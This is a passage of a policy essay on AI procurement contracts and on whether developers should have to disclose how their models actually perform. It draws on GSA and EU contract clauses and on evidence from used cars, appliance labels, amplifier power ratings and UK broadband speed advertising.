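The draft did not guarantee any level of performance, and neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes such a guarantee in the final clause. An agency that finds a poor result can stop using the product, but the rest of the contract determines whether it gets any money back.

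The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, which could include speed under load. Such open wording worries some critics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that one of the listed factors, "unsolicited ideological content", could mean very different things to different people. Contractors would have less to guess about a speed test if the contract specified a load profile and a pass mark.

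GSA's size could turn its terms into a de facto standard. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking. GSA planned to include it in the Schedule update due on 6 November. In April, another law firm, Bradley (2026), expected existing Schedule contractors to have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. Once a vendor has built a way for agencies to test two versions side by side, it can offer the same test to private customers at little extra cost, but it has no duty to do so. An industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, also told Will that parts of the clause could still make it hard for companies to sell to the government.

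### European and local templates

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary templates for public bodies. The Commission supported the work, but the text is not its official position. The clauses largely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. A public buyer can therefore require a vendor to promise a stated accuracy and consistent performance now, although the Act will not require either until December 2027 at the earliest.

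A light version of the model clauses, for AI systems that are not high-risk, also covers accuracy and robustness, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026). Buyers can adapt it to their needs, so they must decide what accuracy to demand and how to measure it. When the first edition came out, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases to fall under the light version (*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*). If so, most buyers would have to make those decisions themselves.

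The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly state and local U.S. governments that San José helped found, uses a questionnaire instead. In its AI FactSheet, a vendor describes the product's training and test data, its performance, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. A vendor that answered fully would have to mention a steep drop in performance on long files.

The fact sheet helps a buyer choose between products, and the European clauses give the buyer terms to enforce after the purchase. A buyer could use both by attaching the completed fact sheet to the contract and making the vendor liable for false answers. IAPP reports that private companies are starting to treat the European clauses as a source of best practice, although this is a contributor's opinion and not a count of contracts.

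### A clause for 10,000 documents a month

None of these texts contains a number that a product has to reach. Suppose a state agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month and wants an AI product to extract the facts that its caseworkers need. The vendor charges $1.20 a document, or $12,000 a month. Whenever the product gets a document wrong, a caseworker spends $30 worth of time putting it right. The agency could write these terms into the contract:

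| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Load profile | 70% of documents under 10 pages, 25% from 10 to 50 pages, 5% longer; a fifth of them scanned; 150 documents an hour |
| Correct answer | Every required fact right, within two minutes |
| Acceptance test | 400 documents chosen at random from the past year, plus 100 long ones, all unseen by the vendor |
| Guaranteed level | 92% correct overall, 85% on long documents |
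| Tolerance | The product passes at 90% overall and 80% on long documents |
| Monitoring | 200 random documents a month, with a combined result every quarter |
| Changes | 30 days' notice, access to both versions, and a new acceptance test before the switch |
| Audit | Records of the model, host and settings behind each answer, and permission for unannounced tests |
| Remedy | $30 for each wrong document beyond the guaranteed 8%, up to the quarter's fees; the right to leave after two failed quarters in a row |

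The acceptance test includes a tolerance because chance affects any test of 400 documents. Without it, a product that was right exactly 92% of the time would fail nearly half the time. With the pass mark at 90%, that product would fail only about 6% of the time, but a product that was right 88% of the time would pass about 12% of the time.

This tolerance is harder to exploit than the 4% that European carmakers could subtract from every CO2 figure. The quarterly result is based on 600 documents, and a vendor that aimed for 90% would fail about half of all quarters, while one that kept its promise of 92% would fail about 3%.

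The agency needs a separate level for long documents because it receives so few of them. If the product were right on 95% of short documents, 91% of medium ones and 60% of long ones, its overall success rate would be 92.25%, enough to meet the guarantee. It would still get 200 of the 500 long documents wrong every month.

Suppose the quarterly sample shows 87% success. At that rate, 30,000 documents would produce 3,900 errors, 1,500 more than the guarantee allows. The extra errors would cost the agency $45,000 in staff time, more than the $36,000 it paid the vendor for the quarter, so the vendor would owe a full refund. If the contract offered only a 10% refund, the agency would get $3,600.

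The actual loss is uncertain, because a result of 87% from 600 documents has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The extra errors could have cost from about $21,000 to $69,000. The parties should agree in advance that the sample result sets the amount owed. They should also name someone to resolve disputes over individual documents, since the result for a single document can determine whether the vendor owes about $18,000 or nothing.

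The clause on changes has to cover more than a new model name, since Claude Code got worse in spring 2026 while its models stayed the same. It should also cover changes to settings, standing instructions, host or numerical precision. Vendors have to fix security faults quickly, so the agency could allow those fixes immediately and retest within ten working days.

GSA's seven-day notice would not be enough on its own. The agency handles about 2,300 documents a week, so if success fell from 92% to 87%, about 115 more would be wrong before the notice arrived. The seven days also start only when the contractor identifies the problem, and Claude Code's users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Monthly sampling gives the agency a chance to detect a decline itself.

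**Audit access.** According to Zava, GSA's final clause requires contractors to provide a summary of which model the system chose for each task, as far as the system records it. This summary could show whether a safety filter had sent some of the buyer's files to a weaker model. An endpoint audit could check the records against the answers.

### When the vendor can't or won't agree

Many buyers get AI through a reseller or a software company that builds on somebody else's model. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that what these vendors can disclose depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. GSA tried to extend its clause to the developer. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft covered the whole supply chain, including companies that might have no part in the government contract. The contractors'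 association PSC (2026) called the clause's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not even know that a contractor is using their model. In the final clause, GSA limited the duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

A performance guarantee requires much less from the developer than disclosure does. A reseller can run the acceptance test on its own service and promise 92% without knowing how the developer trained the model or which scores the developer left out. The reseller will probably charge more for taking the risk.

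A reseller can't promise to keep a model available after its developer retires it. GSA's final clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about a retirement, and to make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava gives a recent example, in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency that heard a week later would have had 54 days left, enough for a 30-day trial if the replacement was ready. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a buyer that relied on them would also have had to rebuild its tests.

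Small buyers have less bargaining power, and monitoring costs them more relative to the vendor's fee. With two reviewers at $5 a check, the agency spends $2,000 a month on monitoring, a sixth of the vendor's fee. A buyer with 500 documents a month would pay the vendor $600 but would need nearly as many checks for the same precision. A large developer will not rewrite its standard terms for a customer worth $7,200 a year. A small buyer could instead pay monthly, test the product during a trial and leave if it does badly. Several small insurers could also agree on one clause, share the cost of a test and negotiate together.

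Even the US government can lack leverage when a product is almost free. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply its model Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. A full refund would return only $0.42 to each agency, so the useful remedies in such a contract are the right to go back to an earlier version or help with the cost of moving to another product.

Buyers could save each other much of this work by publishing their results, but a vendor's terms may forbid it. Software companies have used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses, for decades. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database benchmark in the 1980s showed Oracle's product performing poorly. Under M-25-22, a contract can't stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, but it can still stop the agency from publishing them. The memorandum also required GSA to build an online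 repository, open only to executive branch agencies, for sharing contract language and other purchasing tools.

A buyer that can't get the right to publish everything could ask to share its success rates, load profile and test date with other customers, while keeping the documents and the vendor's technical details private. If the vendor refuses even that, the next insurer or benefits office will have to pay for the same test.

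## Should disclosure of effective performance be mandatory?

Developers with good results have a reason to publish them without a law, but others will do so only if buyers treat missing results as a warning, and many people don't. Studies of household purchases suggest that labels help most when the figures fit the buyer's circumstances. Of the four policies, requiring disclosure only for advertised capabilities avoids most of the objections to a general duty. The United States has had such a rule for amplifiers since 1974, and the UK's guidance on broadband advertising is similar.

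### How hidden quality harms a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $5,000, and only the owners know which are which. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,500. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep them. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left and offer $5,000. Nobody sells a good car, although many buyers would have paid $8,000 for one they knew was good.

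AI developers don't withdraw their good models from sale, but quality that buyers can't see can still affect what developers build. A developer with a limited budget could double its model's context window or make the model more accurate within the existing window. If buyers see only the window's length, doubling it will attract more customers.

AI buyers have some protection used-car buyers lack. They can often pay monthly and cancel, and a developer that disappoints them loses later sales. This protects them better against failures they notice, such as slow answers, than against those they miss, such as a wrong date in a summary nobody checks.

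### Will good developers speak up?

Two 1981 papers gave reasons to think markets can solve this problem without compulsory disclosure, as long as the law punishes lies. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers of good products will reveal their quality and that buyers will take silence as bad news.

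Suppose five developers have success rates on long files of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Buyers know these five figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 70%, from each, so the developers at 90% and 80% gain by publishing. Buyers can now work out that the three silent developers average 60%, so the one at 70% publishes too. The remaining two average 55%, so the developer at 60% also publishes. Only the worst stays silent, and buyers can infer its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

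Unravelling can stop early because disclosure costs money. If testing and publishing cost as much as a developer would gain from buyers believing its score is 8 points higher, a developer that scores 60% will not pay for them to stop buyers assuming it scores 55%. Unravelling can also stop because a silent developer may not have run the test, so buyers can't tell whether it has no result or is hiding a bad one.

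Buyers need figures they can compare. If developers choose their own tests, they can all publish flattering results. This is close to the current situation in AI, where developers publish many scores but rarely the settings used to produce them.

Finally, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then acted. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their decisions. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their expectations.

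In the example of the five developers, if buyers assumed that a silent developer would manage 65%, the 60% and 50% developers could both keep quiet, and buyers would overestimate those two products by 10 points on average. A laboratory game is much simpler than buying software, but the condition about feedback matters in practice. An insurer that chooses a product every two years and rarely learns which summaries were wrong gets little feedback, while a government agency that checks 200 documents a month gets much more.

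An article on VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence", meaning what it may imply when a company discloses nothing. For AI, a simple public register could do this by listing every major model and printing "no result submitted" beside those whose developers had not used the standard test. The register would need a standard test, but it would not force any developer to use it.

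Mandatory disclosure could also prevent duplicate testing, regardless of how buyers interpret a developer's silence. Reading the files for the fictional case-file label would cost about $26,200. If 100 insurers each ran the same test on the same product, they would spend $2.6 million in total on results the developer could have given them all for the cost of one test. No single insurer has much reason to pay for a test that mostly benefits the other 99.

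### Do labels change what people buy?

The evidence comes mainly from cars and appliances, and it is mixed. *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) reports two experiments on people shopping for new cars. At seven Ford dealerships, research assistants with tablets asked customers which vehicles they were considering and how much they drove. A random half then saw what each vehicle would cost them in fuel per year and over the time they planned to own it. The app also compared these costs with everyday purchases, such as 182 gallons of milk. The second experiment was similar but took place online, and participants had to answer a quiz question about the figures correctly before continuing.

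Some months later, the researchers asked what people had bought. Among 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the online panel, the information had no measurable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. At the usual level of statistical confidence, the results rule out gains of more than 1.08 mpg at the dealerships and 0.29 mpg online. When Allcott and Knittel weighted the samples to resemble all American buyers of new cars, these limits rose to 3.14 and 0.62 mpg, so the dealership result is weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

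The experiments tested whether extra, personal information adds anything to the label that new cars in the United States already carried. They did not test whether a label is better than no label. The shoppers may already have known enough, or they may have forgotten the figures by the time they bought. Allcott and Knittel acknowledge that the information could have failed because of timing, trust or presentation.

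An unchanged average can also hide better choices, if some buyers move towards efficient products and others away from them. *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014) found this with air conditioners. The EnergyGuide label on American appliances gives a yearly running cost based on national averages. But the same medium-sized air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida, because Florida is much hotter and its electricity is more expensive.

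In the experiment, 2,440 people each made three hypothetical choices among air conditioners that differed only in price and running cost. Half saw a national figure for running cost and half saw one for their own state. With the national label, people in states with low and high running costs chose about equally efficient machines. With the state label, people chose more efficient machines in high-cost states and less efficient ones in low-cost states. Average efficiency hardly changed, but the total cost of buying and running a machine fell by about $10, and by $23 in the third of states with the highest running costs. Davis and Metcalf estimate the saving at $44.5 million for each year's sales of 4.4 million machines.

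Real shoppers might pay less attention than people in an experiment, who have little else to look at. However, most participants couldn't say afterwards whether their label had used state or national prices. They took the number as given and did not adjust it to their own circumstances. This probably applies widely, including to small deployers reading an AI label, so a calculator that works out a figure for their own mix of files would be more useful than a footnote stating that results vary.

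A simple mark of approval can distract people from better information. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, Houde (2018) studied refrigerator sales at a large American retailer from 2008 to 2011. Every refrigerator carried the detailed EnergyGuide label, and the efficient ones could also carry the Energy Star logo. In 2008, 674 of the 1,483 models in the sample lost the logo, which helped Houde separate its effect from the effect of the refrigerator itself.

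Houde's model divides buyers into three groups. Some paid far more for the Energy Star label than the electricity it would save them was worth. Others, who tended to have higher incomes, ignored the label and responded to local electricity costs. A large group, who tended to have lower incomes, seemed to respond to neither. If manufacturers had behaved the same way without the label, buyers would have been a few dollars better off each without it. In an earlier version, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), Houde estimated that imperfect information cost $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold.

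Manufacturers responded to the Energy Star label, but not entirely to buyers' benefit. Houde (2018), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found that they produced many refrigerators that only just qualified, and that the premium they charged for certified models matched what the average buyer would pay for the logo. A pass mark for AI, such as "certified for long documents", would invite the same behaviour. Publishing the success rate itself would give a developer just above the pass mark a reason to keep improving.

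### Who gains when ratings are gamed?

Gamed ratings don't always leave buyers worse off. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) examines European carmakers, which lowered their official CO2 figures partly by exploiting the test. A carmaker can meet a CO2 limit by improving its engines or by gaming the test. Gaming is cheaper, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers as lower prices, but buyers may choose a car that burns more fuel than they expect. In simulations based on the European market, buyers gained much more from lower prices than they lost from worse choices, even those who believed the ratings. Gaming harmed everyone else through higher emissions.

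This result depends on the CO2 limit. Under an AI disclosure rule with no minimum score, cheating would not save developers any compliance costs, so misleading figures would harm deployers without lowering prices. But cheating would also be less profitable. In a summary of the work for the Cato Institute, Reynaert and Sallee report that a corrective policy such as the CO2 limit roughly triples what one firm gains from gaming when all its rivals are honest. A rule that only informs buyers would therefore lead to less gaming than one that also sets fines, though some would remain.

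### Why an insurer may not behave like a household

None of these studies looked at organisations, which have more reason than households to use a label. A household saves about $10 over the life of an air conditioner. An insurer with 100,000 tasks a year would save $45,000 a year by picking the better of the two products costed earlier, at $9.05 and $8.60 per task including staff time. That saving would justify a few days' work comparing them. Unlike households, organisations can also build figures into their purchasing rules, for example by giving points in a tender for success at a stated file length.

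Organisations have weaknesses as buyers too. The manager who signs the contract is rarely the adjuster who has to correct the summaries, just as employees who drive company cars often don't pay for the fuel. A five-person law firm may choose software about as carefully as a family chooses a refrigerator.

A label can help buyers who never read it, as long as enough others do. Software companies that build on a model will compare figures closely, and their customers benefit from the model they choose. If a few large buyers switch suppliers over a bad result, the developer has to improve the product for everyone. But this works only for tasks that large and small buyers share.

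### Fifty years of amplifier watts

Advertised performance figures were unreliable for home stereo amplifiers long before they were for AI. Manufacturers advertised power in watts but measured it in different ways, and from the mid-1950s the industry failed to agree on a standard. To get a realistic figure, a buyer had to take 10% to 25% off the advertised "music power" and halve what was left, so an advertised 100 watts was really about 38 to 45 watts.

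In 1974, the FTC required anyone who made a claim about an amplifier's power to measure it under conditions based on normal use at home. The room had to be at least 77°F, for example, so that nobody could get a high reading by cooling an amplifier that would overheat in a living room. However, the rule left three important conditions open, and sellers only had to state which values they had used. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) explains how much these conditions can matter:

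| Condition | Effect on the rating of a single amplifier |
|---|---|
| Electrical resistance of the speaker (impedance) | 550 watts at 2 ohms, 350 at 4 ohms, 215 at 8 ohms |
| Distortion allowed | 20 watts at 0.5%, 30 watts at 5% |
| Range of notes tested | Often higher for one middle note than for the full range from bass to piccolo |

In 2000, the FTC stopped requiring sellers to state these conditions in media advertising, though brochures and specification sheets still had to include them. Two decades later, FTC staff reviewing the rule found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with very different power figures. Specification sheets confirmed that the sellers had used different test conditions.

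The FTC decided that stating the conditions was unlikely to prevent deception, because an average buyer could not convert one rating into another. Since August 2024, it has fixed all three conditions at 8 ohms, 20 Hz to 20 kHz (roughly the range of human hearing) and 1% distortion including noise. The FTC had first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, but relaxed it after one commenter pointed out that none of the tube amplifiers *Stereophile* magazine had reviewed in ten years would have passed.

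The same reasoning applies to AI. A specialist can learn a lot from a score reported with its harness, effort setting and prompt, but a small insurer can't work out what the score would have been under other settings. Developers should state their test conditions, but a label for ordinary deployers also requires all developers to test under the same conditions.

Other parts of the amplifier rule would transfer well. An amplifier has to meet the standard at every power level from a quarter of a watt up to the advertised figure. Effective context length works similarly, since the model must also pass at every shorter length tested. Amplifier manufacturers may still advertise ratings from other tests, but less prominently and with the words "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard". They may not put the required information in a footnote, as CoreWeave did with the conditions behind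 its record speed.

The FTC had more trouble deciding how heavy the load should be. A home cinema receiver can drive five or more speakers, and it may deliver less power to each when all of them are loud. Commenters suggested several loads, such as five channels at 70% of full power, but none had evidence of how people use their systems, so the FTC kept its existing minimum of running the front left and right channels at full power. A regulator choosing how many simultaneous users to include in an AI test would first need that kind of evidence from deployers.

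The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents manufacturers, has already petitioned the FTC to change the amended rule or clarify how the new test applies to products that CTA members designed, tested and made before August 2024. According to the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), its chairman has suggested that the agency might exempt these products, along with some devices that have built-in amplifiers. The test works well for separate amplifiers, but for a soundbar it can give a figure that differs from the power the device produces. The White House budget office was reviewing the suggestions.

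### Broadband at eight in the evening

Britain's approach to broadband advertising is less strict in law, but its effect on headline figures is easier to see. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) and its broadcast counterpart (BCAP) write the UK's advertising codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces them. From 2012, CAP and BCAP guidance let providers advertise "up to" a speed that at least 10% of their customers could get. The ASA's research found that most people expected to get at or near the advertised speed, though many were unlikely to.

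The committees consulted on four alternatives: the median speed or the range covering the middle 60% of customers, each measured either over 24 hours or at peak time. All 16 organisations that responded, including the major providers, wanted a change. The committees rejected a range because people tend to overestimate where they will fall in it, and a 24-hour figure because it would not reflect speeds when people use the internet most.

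Since 23 May 2018, the guidance has recommended that broadband advertisements give a speed that at least half of customers can get between 8 and 10 p.m., and call it "average". According to the ASA's *Broadband and telecoms speed claims*, advertisers should be able to prove that their customers get that speed. The guidance is not compulsory, so a provider may use another basis, but if somebody complains, it has to convince the ASA that its approach doesn't mislead.

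Standard packages that had promised up to 17 megabits per second soon typically advertised an average of about 10, according to ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018). The consumer group Which? found that advertised speeds fell by 41% on the cheapest deals and 15% across all the deals it compared from the 12 biggest providers, although nobody's connection had become slower. Advertised speeds on fibre and cable networks hardly changed, and Virgin Media's rose, so the new measure also showed more clearly which technology was reliable.

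Computer Weekly's *Advertised broadband speeds dropping across UK* reports that most providers responded by either cutting their advertised speeds or no longer making speed claims. ISPreview disputed one example, TalkTalk, which was still advertising average speeds on its website, but noticed that big providers had become reluctant to mention upload speeds. Several small providers were still using the old "up to" figures more than two months after the change. Some providers also seemed to be copying their competitors' averages, although different networks should produce different figures.

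British broadband customers also get a personal speed estimate when they order, so the advertised average doesn't have to predict every household's speed. An AI label could work the same way, with a standard figure in the advertisement and an estimate for the deployer's own workload before it signs a contract.

The United States went further in 2024, when the Federal Communications Commission began requiring internet providers to label each plan with its typical speeds and delays, whether or not they advertised its speed.

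### Objections and replies

**Tests become outdated faster than rules can be changed.** OpenAI has stopped recommending two programming benchmarks that it had promoted. If a law had named either one, developers would now have to publish a figure that OpenAI distrusts. In its 2026 priorities, the FTC's current leadership criticises a period of "overactive rulemaking" and says that it will concentrate on enforcing existing laws. The amplifier rule supports caution about new rules, since the FTC took three years and eight months from starting its review to bringing the three fixed conditions into effect.

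The law should require disclosure and leave the test to a technical body that can replace questions and load profiles several times a year. Each result would carry a test version and an expiry date. Legislators would still have to limit what that body could change, because changing the test can in effect change the legal requirement.

**Deployers' uses differ.** CTA made this argument about amplifiers, saying that a single test "does not reflect the diversity of audio products". The FTC replied that CTA had named no affected manufacturers and supplied no data, though the FTC's later concession on soundbars suggests that CTA had a point about some products. But the air-conditioner experiment shows that differences between users are a reason to tailor the figures, not to withhold them. Most people without a local figure seem to have relied on the national one instead of working out their own.

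**The cost would fall hardest on small developers.** The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has recommended that the government remove regulations that keep new companies out and protect established ones. PSC, the contractors' association, thought GSA's draft purchasing clause was unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Producing the fictional label would take about $26,200 of computing at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and checking all 6,000 answers by hand at $5 each would add $30,000. The total, $56,200, is more than 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $1 million a year but negligible for OpenAI.

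Small models are usually much cheaper to run, and a program can score many test answers. The law could reduce the burden of disclosure further by exempting developers below a certain revenue, as long as they didn't advertise the capability to businesses. For open-weight models, the duty could fall on the host that sells access, since only the host knows its own response times and settings. A volunteer who publishes weights without selling anything would then not have to disclose anything.

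**Private testers already publish.** CTA also told the FTC that a rule was unnecessary because most manufacturers of separate amplifiers already used the proposed test conditions. The agency searched the market itself and found otherwise. In AI, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation publish careful independent results, and competition between testers can produce better methods than a regulator would. However, Reuel and colleagues found that nearly every published score comes from a single source, with no other result to compare it with. Private testers also struggle to pay for tests with long inputs. Some developers surely run realistic tests already, and a duty to publish the results would add little to their work.

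One objection to mandatory disclosure is that a label invites gaming. Houde's study of refrigerators and the European CO2 test for cars both support this objection. Appliance makers and carmakers adapted their products to official tests for years. But developers have already done the same with AI benchmarks that no law required, so gaming is more a reason to design the test carefully, with secret questions and access through ordinary customer accounts, than to do without one. It would also help to keep fines and subsidies separate from the score and to publish success rates instead of grades.

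**Compelled statements may violate free speech.** The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies say things. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The government can generally require a seller to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own service if the requirement helps prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome.

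Companies have successfully challenged some disclosure requirements in court. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the National Association of Manufacturers that the government could not make companies say their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed conflict. In 2024, another appeals court sided with X Corp., the owner of the social network X, against a California law that required platforms to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech.

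A statement that a product answered 74% of questions correctly on 600,000-token files is much closer to the lawyers' fees example than to either of these. A developer could still argue that the choice of test is controversial, or that a label such as "unreliable" expresses the government's opinion. The FTC avoided a similar dispute over amplifiers. It had planned to require sellers to say that other ratings did "not meet the FTC standard", but it chose the more neutral "was not tested under the FTC standard" after CTA complained that the original wording disparaged accepted international tests. A duty that applies only when a company advertises a capability is also easier to defend in court than a general one, because it corrects a claim the company chose to make.

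### The four policies compared

| Policy | Closest precedent | What the insurer would see | How a developer could avoid showing a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | Amplifiers before 1974 | Whatever scores developers and testers choose to publish | Publish a different test |
| Voluntary standard | Energy Star | Comparable figures from developers that take part | Stay out |
| Duty on advertised capabilities | Amplifier rule | Comparable figures beside each claim | Stop making the claim |
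| General duty | US fuel-economy label | Comparable figures for every model covered | Game the test |

The UK's broadband guidance falls between the second and third policies because it is officially voluntary, but advertisers that depart from it have to justify doing so.

**Leaving disclosure to the market** costs the least and can adapt the fastest. It is good enough for a large buyer that can run its own trial. Small buyers depend on unravelling, in which the best performers disclose their results and the rest follow because buyers take silence as a bad sign. Unravelling is unlikely to start while every developer can choose its own test.

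**A voluntary standard** would remove that obstacle. The best developers would have a reason to use it, and a public register of those that had not would make non-disclosure easier to notice. The organisers could also find mistakes in the test before anyone was legally required to take it. The main risk is that developers of the weakest products don't disclose and that buyers, like many players in the laboratory game, don't treat this as a bad enough sign.

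**A duty on advertised capabilities** would cover those products if their developers advertised the capability. If the developer of the fictional assistant advertised "one million tokens", it would have to state beside that figure, just as prominently, that the assistant reaches 85% success on files of up to 100,000 tokens. If it advertised fast answers, it would have to give the response time that at least half of customers get during the busiest hours. With 200 users, that is 30 seconds on medium-length files, compared with 14 seconds in a quiet test.

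Dropping the claim would be harder for an AI developer than for a broadband provider. Customers need to know how many tokens a model accepts to write software that uses it, so the developer can't keep the number secret. The amplifier rule covers "any direct or indirect representation" of power, and an AI rule with equally broad wording could cover specification pages as well as advertisements. Benchmark scores are easier to leave out, but developers use them to sell new models and would lose some publicity by omitting them.

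The bigger gap in a rule triggered by advertising claims is that it would miss capabilities nobody advertises. Few developers advertise how often a product answers the same question correctly five times in a row, so the rule would not make them disclose it. Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring developers who make any claim about accuracy to publish a short standard set of results, including results from repeated attempts.

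**A general duty** to disclose would close the gap completely, but it would cost the most and carry the greatest legal risk in the United States. It would cover developers that make no claims and models that few businesses use, and an error in the test would affect every label. It makes most sense where a mistake could harm people who had no part in the purchase, such as patients or job applicants. The EU has taken this approach to accuracy in high-risk systems, although it has not yet specified a common test.

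A voluntary standard is also a useful first step even for those who want a law, because any legal duty needs a working test procedure. After a year or two, the register would show how many developers had taken part and whether the missing ones were mostly those that did badly in independent tests. If nearly all had published comparable results, a law would add little. If the developers advertising the longest context windows had published no results on long files, legislators would have good evidence for requiring disclosure on advertised capabilities, and a tested procedure to include in the law.
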